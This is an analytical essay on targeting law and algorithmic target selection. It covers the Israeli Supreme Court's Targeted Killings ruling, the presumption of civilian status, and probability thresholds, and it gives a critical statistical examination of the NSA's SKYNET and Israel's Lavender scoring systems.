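In *Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel* (HCJ 769/02), usually known as the Targeted Killings case, human rights organisations challenged Israel's policy of killing members of Palestinian armed groups. The Supreme Court declined to rule that such killings are always lawful or always unlawful. Aharon Barak, the court's recently retired president, wrote the main opinion. The government wanted the court to recognise a third category, "unlawful combatants", for people who were neither civilians nor ordinary soldiers, but Barak found too little support for it in existing law. He therefore classed members of these groups as civilians, whom the army could attack only while they took a direct part in hostilities. He treated the protocol's wording on this point as customary law, but the US government does not.

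Barak chose the narrower category but read "direct" broadly, by looking at a person's function. He counted as direct participants people who carry weapons to the place where they will use them, collect intelligence on the army, or drive fighters to or from the hostilities. He also counted anyone who operates or services the fighters' weapons, however far they are from the battlefield. He included drivers who take ammunition to the place from which fighters will use it, which settled for Israel a question that the ICRC's experts were still debating. In a passage that the US manual quotes, the court added those who plan an attack, decide on it or send others to carry it out. The court treated selling food or medicine to fighters, giving them money or general logistical support, and spreading their propaganda as indirect participation.

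The protocol removes protection "for such time" as a civilian participates. Barak found no agreed meaning for these words and described two extremes. A civilian who took part once or sporadically, and then broke away entirely or for a long period, regains protection. A civilian who has made a terrorist organisation his "home", and commits a chain of attacks with short rests between them, loses protection for the whole chain, because each rest is preparation for the next attack. The court called the cases in between grey and said the army must examine them one by one.

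Even against a direct participant, the army has to meet four conditions:

- It must have well-founded information, thoroughly verified, about the person's identity and activities. The burden of proof on the army is heavy, and in case of doubt it must verify carefully before attacking.
- It may not kill the person if it can use a less harmful means, such as arrest and trial, without too much danger to its soldiers.
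- After the attack, there must be a thorough and independent investigation of whether it identified the right person and of the circumstances. In appropriate cases, innocent victims should receive compensation.
- The expected harm to bystanders must be proportionate to the military advantage.

Only the condition on information is mainly about recognition. A classifier might help with verification, but its score measures resemblance to past examples, and the court asked for evidence about a particular person. The arrest condition resembles the restraint on force that Parks criticized in the ICRC's Guidance. Barak thought arrest might be especially practical under military occupation, where the army controls the territory.

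### Differences among allies

Germany and the United Kingdom are both parties to the 1977 protocol, but their manuals support different conclusions about civilian drivers. The 2013 German manual, as quoted in the US manual, counts transporting weapons and ammunition to combat units as direct participation and allows German forces to engage civilians "while performing such actions". The British manual treats direct participation as a question of fact but excludes military transport drivers. This gives an annotator some reason to mark the same people as protected, though the exclusion does not mention ammunition.

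Germany's position on armed groups is closer to the American one. In 2009 a German officer in Kunduz, Afghanistan, called in an airstrike on two stolen fuel tankers that killed many civilians. In closing the criminal case against him, the federal prosecutor general treated Taliban fighters as lawful targets because they were functionally integrated into the group, even if they later took up civilian work. They would become civilians again only by clearly and irrevocably renouncing their role. The US Department of Defense advises lawyers working with coalition partners that allies may reach the same result by different reasoning, though the example of the drivers suggests that their results may also differ.

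### The rule on doubt

Article 50 of the protocol presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not specify how much doubt is required. If any doubt were enough, hardly any attack on a person out of uniform would be lawful. When the United Kingdom joined in 1998, it declared that the rule applies only where substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect their own troops. France made a similar declaration about the safety of troops when it joined in 2001.

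The United States never joined Additional Protocol I, and at first denied that it was bound by the protocol's rule that a person is presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt. The Defense Department wrote in its 2015 Law of War Manual that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects" (quoted in *2023 DoD Manual Revision – A Commentary on the Amendments*, Articles of War, 2023). The department feared that fighters would exploit a presumption by hiding among civilians, putting those civilians in more danger.

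On 31 July 2023 the Department of Defense reversed its position in a revision of its Law of War Manual. Under the new wording, given in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision – The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, commanders "must presume" that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The presumption is the starting point for a commander's good-faith judgement. In an account published in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, the department's general counsel also pointed to a new subsection on feasible precautions to verify targets. The department's official release added that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance", on a good-faith assessment of what they know.

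American lawyers disagreed about the change. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) calls it a well-intended mistake that could endanger civilians and warfighters. In Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision – Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, a military lawyer objects that targeting almost always involves some doubt, and that the manual does not specify how certain a commander must be to overcome the presumption. Every military practitioner this lawyer had spoken to disliked the change. Michael Meier, another contributor to the series, thought the presumption already reflected US practice, but the second *Practical Concerns* post disputes his evidence. In *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, Voss (2023) expects the change to have little effect and finds that it creates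 confusion about how to implement it.

The July 2023 text still appears to be in force, since none of the twelve newest articles in Just Security's *Law of War Manual* collection in late November 2026 reports a later edition. The presumption has stayed the same, but commanders have lost some of the help they had in checking whether it holds. In 2025 the Pentagon ended a programme, launched in 2022, that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and closer analysis of the risk to them before an attack, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that the backlash may lead to a partial restoration.

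### Doubt as a threshold

A program that decides whether to strike needs a number where the law has the word "doubt". Let *p* be the probability that a person is a lawful target. Suppose that a correct strike is worth *B*, a wrongful one costs *H*, and holding fire is worth zero. The expected value of attacking is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*,

which is positive only when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

If a wrongful strike is as bad as a correct one is good, the threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. A rule that forbids attack whenever there is any doubt would amount to making *H* infinite.

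The British and French declarations can be represented by adding a term to this formula. If sparing a real fighter does harm *M*, because the fighter may then kill soldiers, the threshold falls to *H* / (*H* + *B* + *M*). With *H* = 9 and *B* = 1, it is 90% when *M* is zero but 60% when *M* is 5. The formula shows only how far the threshold falls. Whether danger to the attacker's own side should lower the required certainty this much is a moral and legal question. *M* would often be smaller for an unmanned weapon with no friendly troops nearby.

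The probability also depends on what share of the people in the area are fighters. If a classifier for fighters had the same error rates as the one for troop carriers, and one person in ten were a fighter, *p* for a marked person would again be about 67%. Attacking everyone it marks would have a positive expected value only if *H* were less than twice *B*. In a village with 10 fighters among 1,000 people, the same classifier would mark 9 fighters and about 50 civilians, and *p* would drop to about 15%. Attacking would then have a positive expected value only if killing a civilian by mistake mattered less than a fifth as much as killing a fighter. A commander who does not know roughly how many civilians are present cannot work out *p*, which is one reason mapping them matters.

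No treaty assigns a value to *H* or *B*, and neither the 2023 manual nor the Israeli judgment sets a percentage. The argument for setting one starts with the military lawyer's complaint that nobody can advise a commander to overcome a presumption without knowing what would overcome it. The complaint is stronger for software, because an engineer or a procurement office will choose the value if the law does not.

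*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* makes the opposing case, defending autonomous weapons against the charge that they inherently breach the law. It relies on the "Rendulic rule", from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, under which commanders answer only for their assessment of the information reasonably available to them at the time. Under this rule, an infantryman clearing a trench must meet a higher standard than a pilot overhead because he can see and hear more. On this view, applying a fixed percentage would mean ignoring circumstances that judges are legally required to consider.

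In the trench example, *p* varies with the observer, but the required *p* need not, since the infantryman and the pilot could apply the same threshold to different information. A better objection to a fixed threshold is that *H* and *B* change from one attack to the next, because one fighter may be about to fire a rocket at a town while another is asleep. The law could still set a minimum, such as 95%, and let commanders demand more. But a minimum would help only if the probabilities were trustworthy, and for some questions nobody has the data to test them. Engineers can check how often a classifier mistakes a shovel for a rifle, but to check a 95% estimate that a farmer will lay another mine, they would need to know what many similar farmers went on to do when nobody attacked them. The ICRC's view that such assessments cannot be reduced to numerical values is strongest for predictions like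 this one.

### Six people under three sets of rules

A threshold deals with doubt about the facts, but lawyers can disagree even when the facts are certain. The table applies the ICRC Guidance, the US manual and the Israeli judgment to six people whose activities are fully known. None of them is in uniform, and only the cook is a known member of the group. "Probably" means that the answer follows from the text's general rule but the text gives no matching example, and "unclear" means that the text leaves the question open.

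| Person | ICRC Guidance | US manual | Israeli judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard with a rifle, defending the group's weapons store against an army raid | Yes, while guarding | Yes | Probably yes: he carries arms where he will use them against the army |
| Driver taking ammunition to a firing position | Yes, during the delivery | Yes | Yes |
| Cook who has sworn loyalty to the group and only cooks | No | Yes, at any time | Probably no: general logistical support is indirect |
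| Bomb-maker at home, building for general stock | No, though the experts were divided on bomb-making | Unclear: yes if close to the bombs' use, or if his work makes him a functional member | Unclear: servicing weapons counts at any distance, but the court did not rule on making them |
| Farmer at work the morning after laying a mine, his only known attack | No | Unclear: no if isolated, yes if part of a pattern | Unclear: one act, but no long break yet |
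| Lookout phoning an ambush party as soldiers approach | Yes, while doing so | Yes | Yes, as someone collecting intelligence on the army |

The three sets of rules agree on the guard, the driver and the lookout, who are all contributing to a particular fight at the time. They differ on people who support the group away from the fighting, and on how long an act continues to count. If the driver were heading for a depot some way behind the front, his label would become uncertain under all three. The Guidance has no example of such a delivery. Under the US manual, it matters whether the supply is close to its use in time or place. Barak asked whether the ammunition was going to the place from which fighters would use it.

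Suppose that developers collect 600 video clips, 100 of each person, and that annotators know all the facts in the table. Under the Guidance, they would label 300 clips as lawful targets. Under the US manual, they would label at least 400, because it adds the cooks, and as many as 600, depending on how they resolved the two unclear rows. If they marked the unclear cases as protected, a classifier that reproduced the US labels perfectly would produce 100 false positives among the 300 clips of people the Guidance protects, a rate of 33%. None of these errors would come from misidentifying what someone was doing. If the annotators marked the unclear cases as targets, the rate would be 100%.

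More footage would not reduce this disagreement. The developers could label the facts, such as "delivering ammunition to a firing position", and let each state apply its own rule afterwards. The legal choice would then be visible, and a coalition could share the data. But the annotators would need sources other than the video for some of the facts in the table's first column, including an oath, a bomb's intended use and a farmer's previous record.

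## SKYNET and US strikes based on patterns of behaviour

In its campaign against al-Qaeda and the Taliban, the United States killed many people whose names it did not know. A "personality strike" is an attack on an identified person. In a "signature strike", the attacker chooses people because their behaviour fits a pattern, or signature, that officials associate with fighters. The CIA began relying on signature strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas in 2008. People chose the targets and fired the missiles, so the drones were not autonomous weapons. But a signature resembles a target profile because it uses observable features to stand in for a legal category.

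Attacking someone without knowing their name is not unlawful in itself, since soldiers rarely know the names of the people they shoot at. The legal question is whether the behaviour is good enough evidence that the person is a lawful target. In *One Hell of a Killing Machine* (2013), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller considered some of the reported signatures adequate, such as transporting weapons, and others inadequate, such as being a man of military age in an area of known militant activity. The *New York Times* article *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will* (Becker and Shane, 2012) reported complaints from State Department officials that the CIA's criteria were too lax. One joke was that when the agency saw "three guys doing jumping jacks", it thought it had found a training camp. Sceptics pointed out that men loading fertiliser onto a truck could be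 bomb-makers or farmers.

The US government defended its strikes as lawful acts of war against al-Qaeda and as self-defence. Some lawyers disputed whether there was an armed conflict in Pakistan at all. In 2013 President Obama issued guidance for strikes outside active war zones, which required "near certainty" that no non-combatants would be hurt. *The Techno-Legal Co-production of Terrorist Suspects* (Anwar and Klonowska, 2025) points out that the guidance still allowed agencies to kill someone whose full name they did not know, if they had used all reasonably available means to identify the person.

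A strike in January 2015 showed the limits of near certainty. After hundreds of hours of surveillance, the CIA concluded that a compound near the Afghan border belonged to al-Qaeda and that no civilians were there. The strike killed an al-Qaeda leader and two aid workers whom the group was holding hostage, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. The analysts were right about who used the compound but missed the hostages because their captors had kept them out of sight.

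### How SKYNET scored phones

Analysts watching drone video can study only a few places at a time, whereas phone records cover whole populations. On 8 May 2015 the news site The Intercept published slides from the whistleblower Edward Snowden about SKYNET, a programme of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications. The main set, NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), dates from June 2012 and describes an experiment to find couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders.

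The analysts searched about 55 million "selectors", or phone identifiers, seen in Pakistan and not known to have been outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. Their metadata came from major Pakistani telecom providers and showed where a phone was and which numbers it contacted, but not what anyone said. The Intercept's second *SKYNET* document (2015) lists some of the patterns that interested the agency, including trips from Peshawar to Lahore and back, overnight stays, visits to airports, receiving calls but making none, and frequently switching off the phone or swapping handsets.

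For the courier experiment, the analysts reduced each phone's history to 80 features and looked for phones that resembled those of known couriers. They had only seven known examples, each a phone number paired with a SIM card identity. To test a method, they held out each of the seven in turn, trained on the other six, and checked how highly the held-out phone scored. For comparison, they drew 100,000 random Pakistani selectors and assumed that none belonged to a courier.

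The analysts' simplest method measured how close each phone was to the average courier. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, did much better. Each tree is trained on a random part of the data and sorts phones through yes-or-no tests, such as whether a phone connected to more than a certain number of masts. A phone's score is in effect the share of trees that classify it as a courier's. The analysts then added training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns.

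| Method | Training examples of couriers | False-alarm rate when missing half the couriers | Numbers already under surveillance in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 50% | 0.64 expected |
| Distance from the average courier, all features | Known couriers | 20% | Not given |
| Random forest | Known couriers | 0.18% | 5 |
| Random forest | Known couriers and numbers from reports | 0.008% | 21 |

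The seemingly impressive result in the last row rests on only seven cases. If the forest caught four of the seven, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 90%. The extra training examples cut the false-alarm rate by a factor of more than 20, but the result got slightly worse on another measure in the slides, which rewards ranking the held-out courier near the top. Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020) explain in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* why such data mislead. When a dataset has many features and few known terrorists, some features will separate the terrorists from everyone else by chance, and a program that relies on them will do worse on new people than in its test.

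The data scientist Patrick Ball made a harsher criticism in 2016, telling Ars Technica that the results would be "ridiculously optimistic" if the NSA had tested its model on the same records it used for training. The slides show that the analysts did hold out each known courier, which answers the simplest form of this objection. But this is a weak test if the held-out courier travelled with the other six, and the analysts also used the same seven cases to choose the best of several methods.

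### The base-rate arithmetic

A false-alarm rate of 0.008% means eight false alarms per 100,000 phones. Applied to the whole population, it gives

0.00008 × 55,000,000 = 4,400 false alarms.

At the earlier rate of 0.18%, there would be 99,000 false alarms. The lower rate is based on only about eight false alarms in a test of 100,000 phones, so allowing for chance alone, the true number for the population could be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700. *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* (McKendrick, 2019) gives a figure of about 15,000, but it applies the rate to everyone in Pakistan, while the NSA searched 55 million selectors. The number of selectors also differs from the number of people, because one person may use several phones.

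The number of false alarms hardly depends on how many couriers there are, but the share of flagged phones that belong to couriers does. If there are *K* couriers' phones and the program catches half of them, that share is

0.5*K* / (0.5*K* + 4,400).

| Couriers' phones in the population | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Share of flagged phones that are couriers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4,400 | 0.1% |
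| 100 | 50 | 4,400 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 4,400 | 10% |
| 8,800 | 4,400 | 4,400 | 50% |

Al-Qaeda's leaders were in hiding and are unlikely to have used thousands of couriers. If couriers used 100 phones, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million before even half the flagged phones belonged to couriers. A test on 100,000 phones could not show that a program had reached that rate, because the test would probably produce no false alarms even if the true rate were several times higher.

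Other mass screening has the same problem. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) cites an estimate that the EU's screening of air passengers would wrongly flag 500,000 people a year even if it were 99.9% accurate. The authorities check those passengers further and can clear them.

The same figures support a defence of SKYNET. A courier's phone was 6,250 times as likely to be flagged as anyone else's (50% divided by 0.008%). If 100 of the phones belonged to couriers, a flag would raise the chance that a phone was a courier's from 1 in 550,000 to about 1 in 89. A 1 in 89 chance is far too low to justify killing anyone, but an agency deciding whose phone to examine next might find it very useful. McKendrick roughly agrees, concluding that the model was not effective in its own right but that seemingly harmless data may help identify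 people with close links to terrorism.

The NSA also did not have to use all 4,400. Its analysts looked at the 500 highest-scoring numbers and found that 21 were already under surveillance, about 33 times as many as chance would produce. They took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". But the agency's own figure for chance implies that it was already monitoring around 70,000 of the 55 million numbers, and few of those can have belonged to couriers. According to The Intercept (2015), the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The overlap shows that the program could find people who interested the NSA, a much broader category than couriers.

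### Ahmad Zaidan

Among the phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide about him shows his photograph, a terrorist watch-list number, and a description of him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who works for Al Jazeera. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and received his taped messages, and his work required him to travel and meet militants. Peter Bergen, a journalist who had also interviewed bin Laden, called him first class and said that by this standard any journalist who spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect.

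The label may not have come from SKYNET. As The Intercept points out, the watch-list number suggests the government already had a file on Zaidan, and the slides give no evidence for the accusation. Files from bin Laden's compound, which US forces raided in 2011, support Zaidan's account. In one letter, bin Laden discussed him as a journalist whose planned documentary might be useful, and in another he worried that the Americans might be tracking him.

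If Zaidan was only a journalist, the program still measured his behaviour correctly, because he did move and make calls like a courier. In that case, the proxy failed because reporters who cover al-Qaeda visit the same places as its couriers and contact some of the same people. The slides present his high score as a finding. It was probably a false positive, but it looked like a success because he had already been accused.

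### From a score to a strike

The slides do not show that a SKYNET score led to a strike. Anwar and Klonowska write that drones attacked some people on the programme's list, but the slides record no such attack. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used the results. Anwar and Klonowska found little reliable information about the programme after 2016 and could not establish whether it had ended.

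In a 2014 debate about the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, said that "we kill people based on metadata", but added that the government did not use those records in this way. His remark is good evidence that metadata contributed to strikes, but not that a classifier's score alone was ever enough for one.

Zaidan sued in 2017, arguing that his appearance in SKYNET meant he was probably on the government's kill list. The judge dismissed his claim the following year because, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018) explains, she was not persuaded that people in an intelligence database were necessarily on the kill list too. Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who had survived five air attacks in Syria, sued with him. An appeals court dismissed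 Kareem's case in 2021 because, as Klehm reports, no facts established that the missiles were American or aimed at him. Neither ruling decided whether scores influence strikes, and secrecy prevents anyone else from settling the question.

Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* gives the most plausible account, that SKYNET was probably one source of intelligence among several. The second set of slides supports this, since it provides for a "human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritise the travel reports. If SKYNET was part of a decision-support system in this way, there is no particular legal reason to treat its output differently from a tip from an informant, who may also be wrong. The legal concern is how much weight the people choosing targets give it. The article argues that if they followed the scores uncritically, the legal problems would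 be nearly identical to those of an autonomous weapon.

Even a classifier that identified couriers perfectly would not establish that they were lawful targets. A man who carries letters for al-Qaeda's leaders might count as a functional member of the group under the US manual. Under the ICRC's Guidance, he would keep his protection unless his deliveries were an integral part of particular operations or his lasting role otherwise amounted to a combat function. Just Security warns that relying on metadata could mean judging people by whom they associate with instead of what they have done. Civilians would also find it hard to protect themselves, because they know to avoid picking up a rifle but not which journeys or phone habits look suspicious.

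### How records of the dead become labels

To measure how often its strikes hit the right people, a government has to decide who the dead were. Becker and Shane reported that the Obama administration in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Officials defended this as simple logic, arguing that anyone in an area of known terrorist activity, or found with a senior al-Qaeda operative, was probably "up to no good".

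The administration denied following such a rule, stating in 2013 and again in 2016 that it did not deem all military-age men near a target to be combatants. In its 2016 summary, it estimated that 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities between 2009 and 2015 had killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. It acknowledged that non-governmental organisations' estimates of non-combatant deaths ranged from about 200 to slightly more than 900, but said that the government had intelligence that these organisations lacked. That is a fair point, but outsiders cannot check the intelligence. *Double Standards* (2021), a study of US strikes in Pakistan, quotes the person who wrote Obama's near-certainty policy as saying that "the U.S. figures undercount civilian casualties".

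The military's record-keeping in Afghanistan resembled the practice that Becker and Shane described. In October 2015 The Intercept published the "Drone Papers", a leak that included documents on a special operations campaign called Haymaker. Between January 2012 and February 2013, the campaign's airstrikes killed more than 200 people, of whom 35 were the intended targets. The military recorded the others as "enemy killed in action" too. According to The Intercept's anonymous source, men kept that designation unless evidence emerged that they had not been enemy fighters. Many of them may have been fighters, since commanders often travel with armed men, but the records do not show how many because the designation did not require confirmation.

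A record like this becomes a label if someone uses it to train or test a classifier. Suppose that strikes kill 30 fighters, 50 male civilians, and 20 women and children, and nobody identifies the male civilians. The record would show 80 enemies and 20 civilians. A classifier that had selected all 100 people would appear to be right 80% of the time, when the true figure was 30%. A new version trained on the record would learn to classify men like those 50 as enemies, and further strikes on such men would seem to confirm the classification. More data would make this worse, because each unidentified male civilian would add another wrong label.

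No public evidence shows that the United States trained a classifier on its records of the dead, but the SKYNET analysts did use earlier suspicions as labels. They trained on phone numbers from reports that mentioned couriers, and judged the results partly by how many high scorers the agency was already watching. Better labels would require someone to establish who the dead were, through an independent investigation like the one Israel's Supreme Court required after each targeted killing. A drone crew can count bodies from the air, but establishing what a dead man had been doing usually requires witnesses, relatives or documents.

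## Lavender and the scoring of people in Gaza

Israel's Lavender system gave almost everyone in the Gaza Strip a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The NSA had used SKYNET for a narrower search, looking for a few couriers among millions of phones. Lavender's name became public on 3 April 2024, almost six months into the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister site Local Call, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. Lavender is a decision-support system, so it proposed people as targets and officers approved the strikes.

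### The officers' account and the army's

According to the six officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, about one in 60 of Gaza's population. In the first weeks of the war the army relied on it almost completely and let officers adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, checking only that the target was male. The army had approved this use of the lists after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The officers therefore knew that roughly one mark in ten was an error, and that some of the people marked had little or no connection to an armed group.

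All six officers are anonymous. The Guardian published a parallel report, but The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* notes that it had the same sources, so it does not independently confirm the first report. Former senior military officials later told the Washington Post, whose investigation the NZ Herald republished, that an internal audit had found some of the army's AI systems for processing Arabic to be inaccurate because they failed to interpret key slang.

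The army denied using AI to identify members of armed groups or to predict whether someone was one. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) quotes the army's description of the tool as a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) summarises an official army statement that analysts verify whether each target meets the criteria of international law and internal directives. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Israel says a human operator must always approve lethal action and compares the system to a glorified Excel sheet. The army also told the Washington Post, in a passage reproduced on Slashdot, that such tools had if anything "minimized collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate.

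The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation. In it, the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this tool was either Lavender or a system based on the same technology. The army's claim about approval conflicts less with the officers' account. Both say that a person approved each strike, but they disagree about what that person did beforehand. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence, so the evidence on that point comes mainly from the officers.

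### Learning from a list of known members

Taylor Kate Woodcock, an international lawyer, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, published *Automating Civilian Harm*, a paper on Lavender, in June 2026. In an interview about the paper (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*), Rehak lists the kinds of data Israel holds on Gaza: phone locations and contacts, video surveillance, satellite and drone images, payments, movements, and family relations. He says Lavender combined such data through a method called positive-unlabelled learning.

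An ordinary classifier trains on examples of both answers, such as troop carriers and civilian trucks. An army fighting an insurgent group may have a list of confirmed members, but it rarely has a list of confirmed non-members. In positive-unlabelled learning, everyone who is not on the list goes into the training data as "unlabelled", a mixture of civilians and members whom the army has not yet found. The program learns to estimate the chance that a person with features *x* is on the list. If the known members are a random selection of all members, and the army knows a share *c* of them, then

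P(member | *x*) = P(known member | *x*) / *c*.

Suppose a neighbourhood of 1,000 people includes 100 members, of whom the army knows 20, so *c* is 0.2. Fifty residents share a pattern of calls and journeys, and 8 of them are known members. The chance that someone with this pattern is a known member is 16%, and dividing by 0.2 gives an 80% chance that the person is a member. On that estimate, about 32 of the other 42 residents with the pattern are members the army has not identified.

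Both assumptions are doubtful in practice. The value of *c* depends on the total number of members, which the army doesn't know. If the neighbourhood had 50 members, the army would already know 40% of them, and the same pattern would indicate a 40% chance of membership instead of 80%. Armies also don't discover members at random. They may find those who are careless with their phones or hold a public position, and a program trained on these people will look for others like them.

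A wrong value of *c* changes every probability by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The program could still help an analyst decide whose file to open first, even if nobody knew how many people at the top of the list were members. Human Rights Watch criticises the method for relying largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That criticism is fair if nobody checks the scores, but less so if they only guide further investigation.

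The lack of confirmed civilians also makes errors hard to count. A high-scoring person who is not on the list may be a civilian or an undiscovered member, whom the army built the system to find. The SKYNET analysts avoided this problem by assuming that their random phones did not belong to couriers. An army that expects to find thousands of unknown members cannot assume this, so it has to investigate a sample of the people it has marked.

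*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) describes Lavender differently, as "supervised classification" in which people write down the attributes of a Hamas member and the machine finds Palestinians who fit. The 2023 presentation, which described positive-unlabelled learning, is better evidence because it came from the officer in charge of data science, though it may concern a related tool. The difference matters for legal scrutiny because a lawyer could object to an attribute on a written list, but in positive-unlabelled learning the people already labelled as members in effect define membership.

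Some of the people on that list were apparently not fighters. Hamas was Gaza's government as well as an armed group, and it employed police officers, clerks and rescue workers. The training data included some civil defence workers, according to the April 2024 investigation as reported by Fortune (2024). Access Now, a digital rights group, refers more generally to non-combatant employees of the Hamas government. Civil defence workers put out fires and dig people out of rubble, and Additional Protocol I gives them specific protection. A program trained on one rescue worker's phone data will tend to give high scores to that worker's colleagues, who call the same people and drive to the same bombed streets.

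Human Rights Watch found clues about the other features in a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, which describes a very similar "target machine". Its signs of suspicion include sharing a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. The war would have made some of these signs much less informative. On 13 October 2023 Israel ordered more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes. If 2% of civilians and 20% of fighters changed address in a normal month, a change of address would multiply the odds that someone was a fighter by ten. If 80% of both groups moved after the order, moving would no longer help distinguish fighters from civilians, but a model trained before the war would still raise the scores of everyone who had moved. No public evidence shows whether the army retrained Lavender to correct for this.

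### Moving the threshold

Israeli officers decided what score was high enough to mark someone as a target. One of them told Abraham that the number of people marked kept changing because it depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. When the army used a broader definition, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. *Metadata Massacres*, a newsletter retelling the investigation, describes the army raising or lowering the threshold according to how many targets it wanted to process.

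The newsletter is a weak source by itself, but the army was certainly under pressure to find more targets. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an essay for +972, Ben Daniel (2026) cites a newspaper account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. That total includes buildings, many of which may have come from a separate system called the Gospel, and it does not show how many targets Lavender supplied.

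Lowering the threshold also means that an earlier error rate may no longer apply. Suppose an army marks 20,000 people, and a sample shows that 10% of the marks are wrong, or 2,000 people. The army then lowers the threshold to mark 37,000. The 17,000 new people resemble known members less closely, so the error rate among them might be 30%, or 5,100 people. The full list would contain 7,100 errors, or 19%, but officers who remembered the sample would still believe the rate was 10%. The officers' account doesn't establish whether the army checked its sample at the threshold that later produced 37,000 marks.

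The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reports that Israel routinely ran its AI systems with as little as 80% confidence that a target was legitimate. If 80% was a well-calibrated probability, one in five people marked at that level would be wrongly marked. If it was only a score of 80 out of 100, the actual probability might be almost anything.

### What the 10% error rate measures

If the sample contained 300 people, the true error rate could be between about 7% and 14% because of chance alone. Out of 37,000 people, between 2,600 and 5,200 would then have been wrongly marked. This range assumes that the checkers judged everyone in the sample correctly. If they used the same intelligence files that had produced the scores, they would have missed the errors in those files.

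Even a perfect check would have measured errors only against the army's own label. The checkers asked whether each person was affiliated with Hamas, but the legal test is whether the person was a fighting member or was directly participating in hostilities. The difference could be large. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people and investigators later learn exactly what each of them does.

| What the marked person does | Number | Wide definition: anyone who belongs to Hamas or works for it | Narrow definition: a lasting role in the fighting |
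|---|---|---|---|
| Fights or commands fighters | 500 | Correct | Correct |
| Cooks, recruits or raises money for the military wing | 150 | Correct | Error |
| Works as a police officer, rescue worker or ministry clerk | 250 | Correct | Error |
| Has no role in Hamas | 100 | Error | Error |
| **Error rate** | | **10%** | **50%** |

The army would report 90% accuracy, and a lawyer applying the ICRC's test would find that half of the people marked were protected civilians. Neither would be wrong about the facts. Under the US manual, the lawyer would probably accept the 150 support workers as members, which would lower the error rate to 35%. The wide definition also goes beyond Israeli law as the country's Supreme Court described it in 2006, when the court treated general logistical support as indirect participation.

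These numbers are invented, and the real mixture may have been better or worse. Human Rights Watch has reason to worry about broad definitions because, in the West Bank, the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as "terrorist groups" and detained people merely for belonging to such groups. If similar definitions shaped Lavender's training list, the system would reproduce them. The reports of civil defence workers in the training data make it more plausible that they did.

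The choice of definition also changes how much doubt an attacker accepts. In this example, a marked person has a 90% chance of being a lawful target under the wide definition but only a 50% chance under the narrow one. An officer told only that the system was 90% accurate could not know which figure applied.

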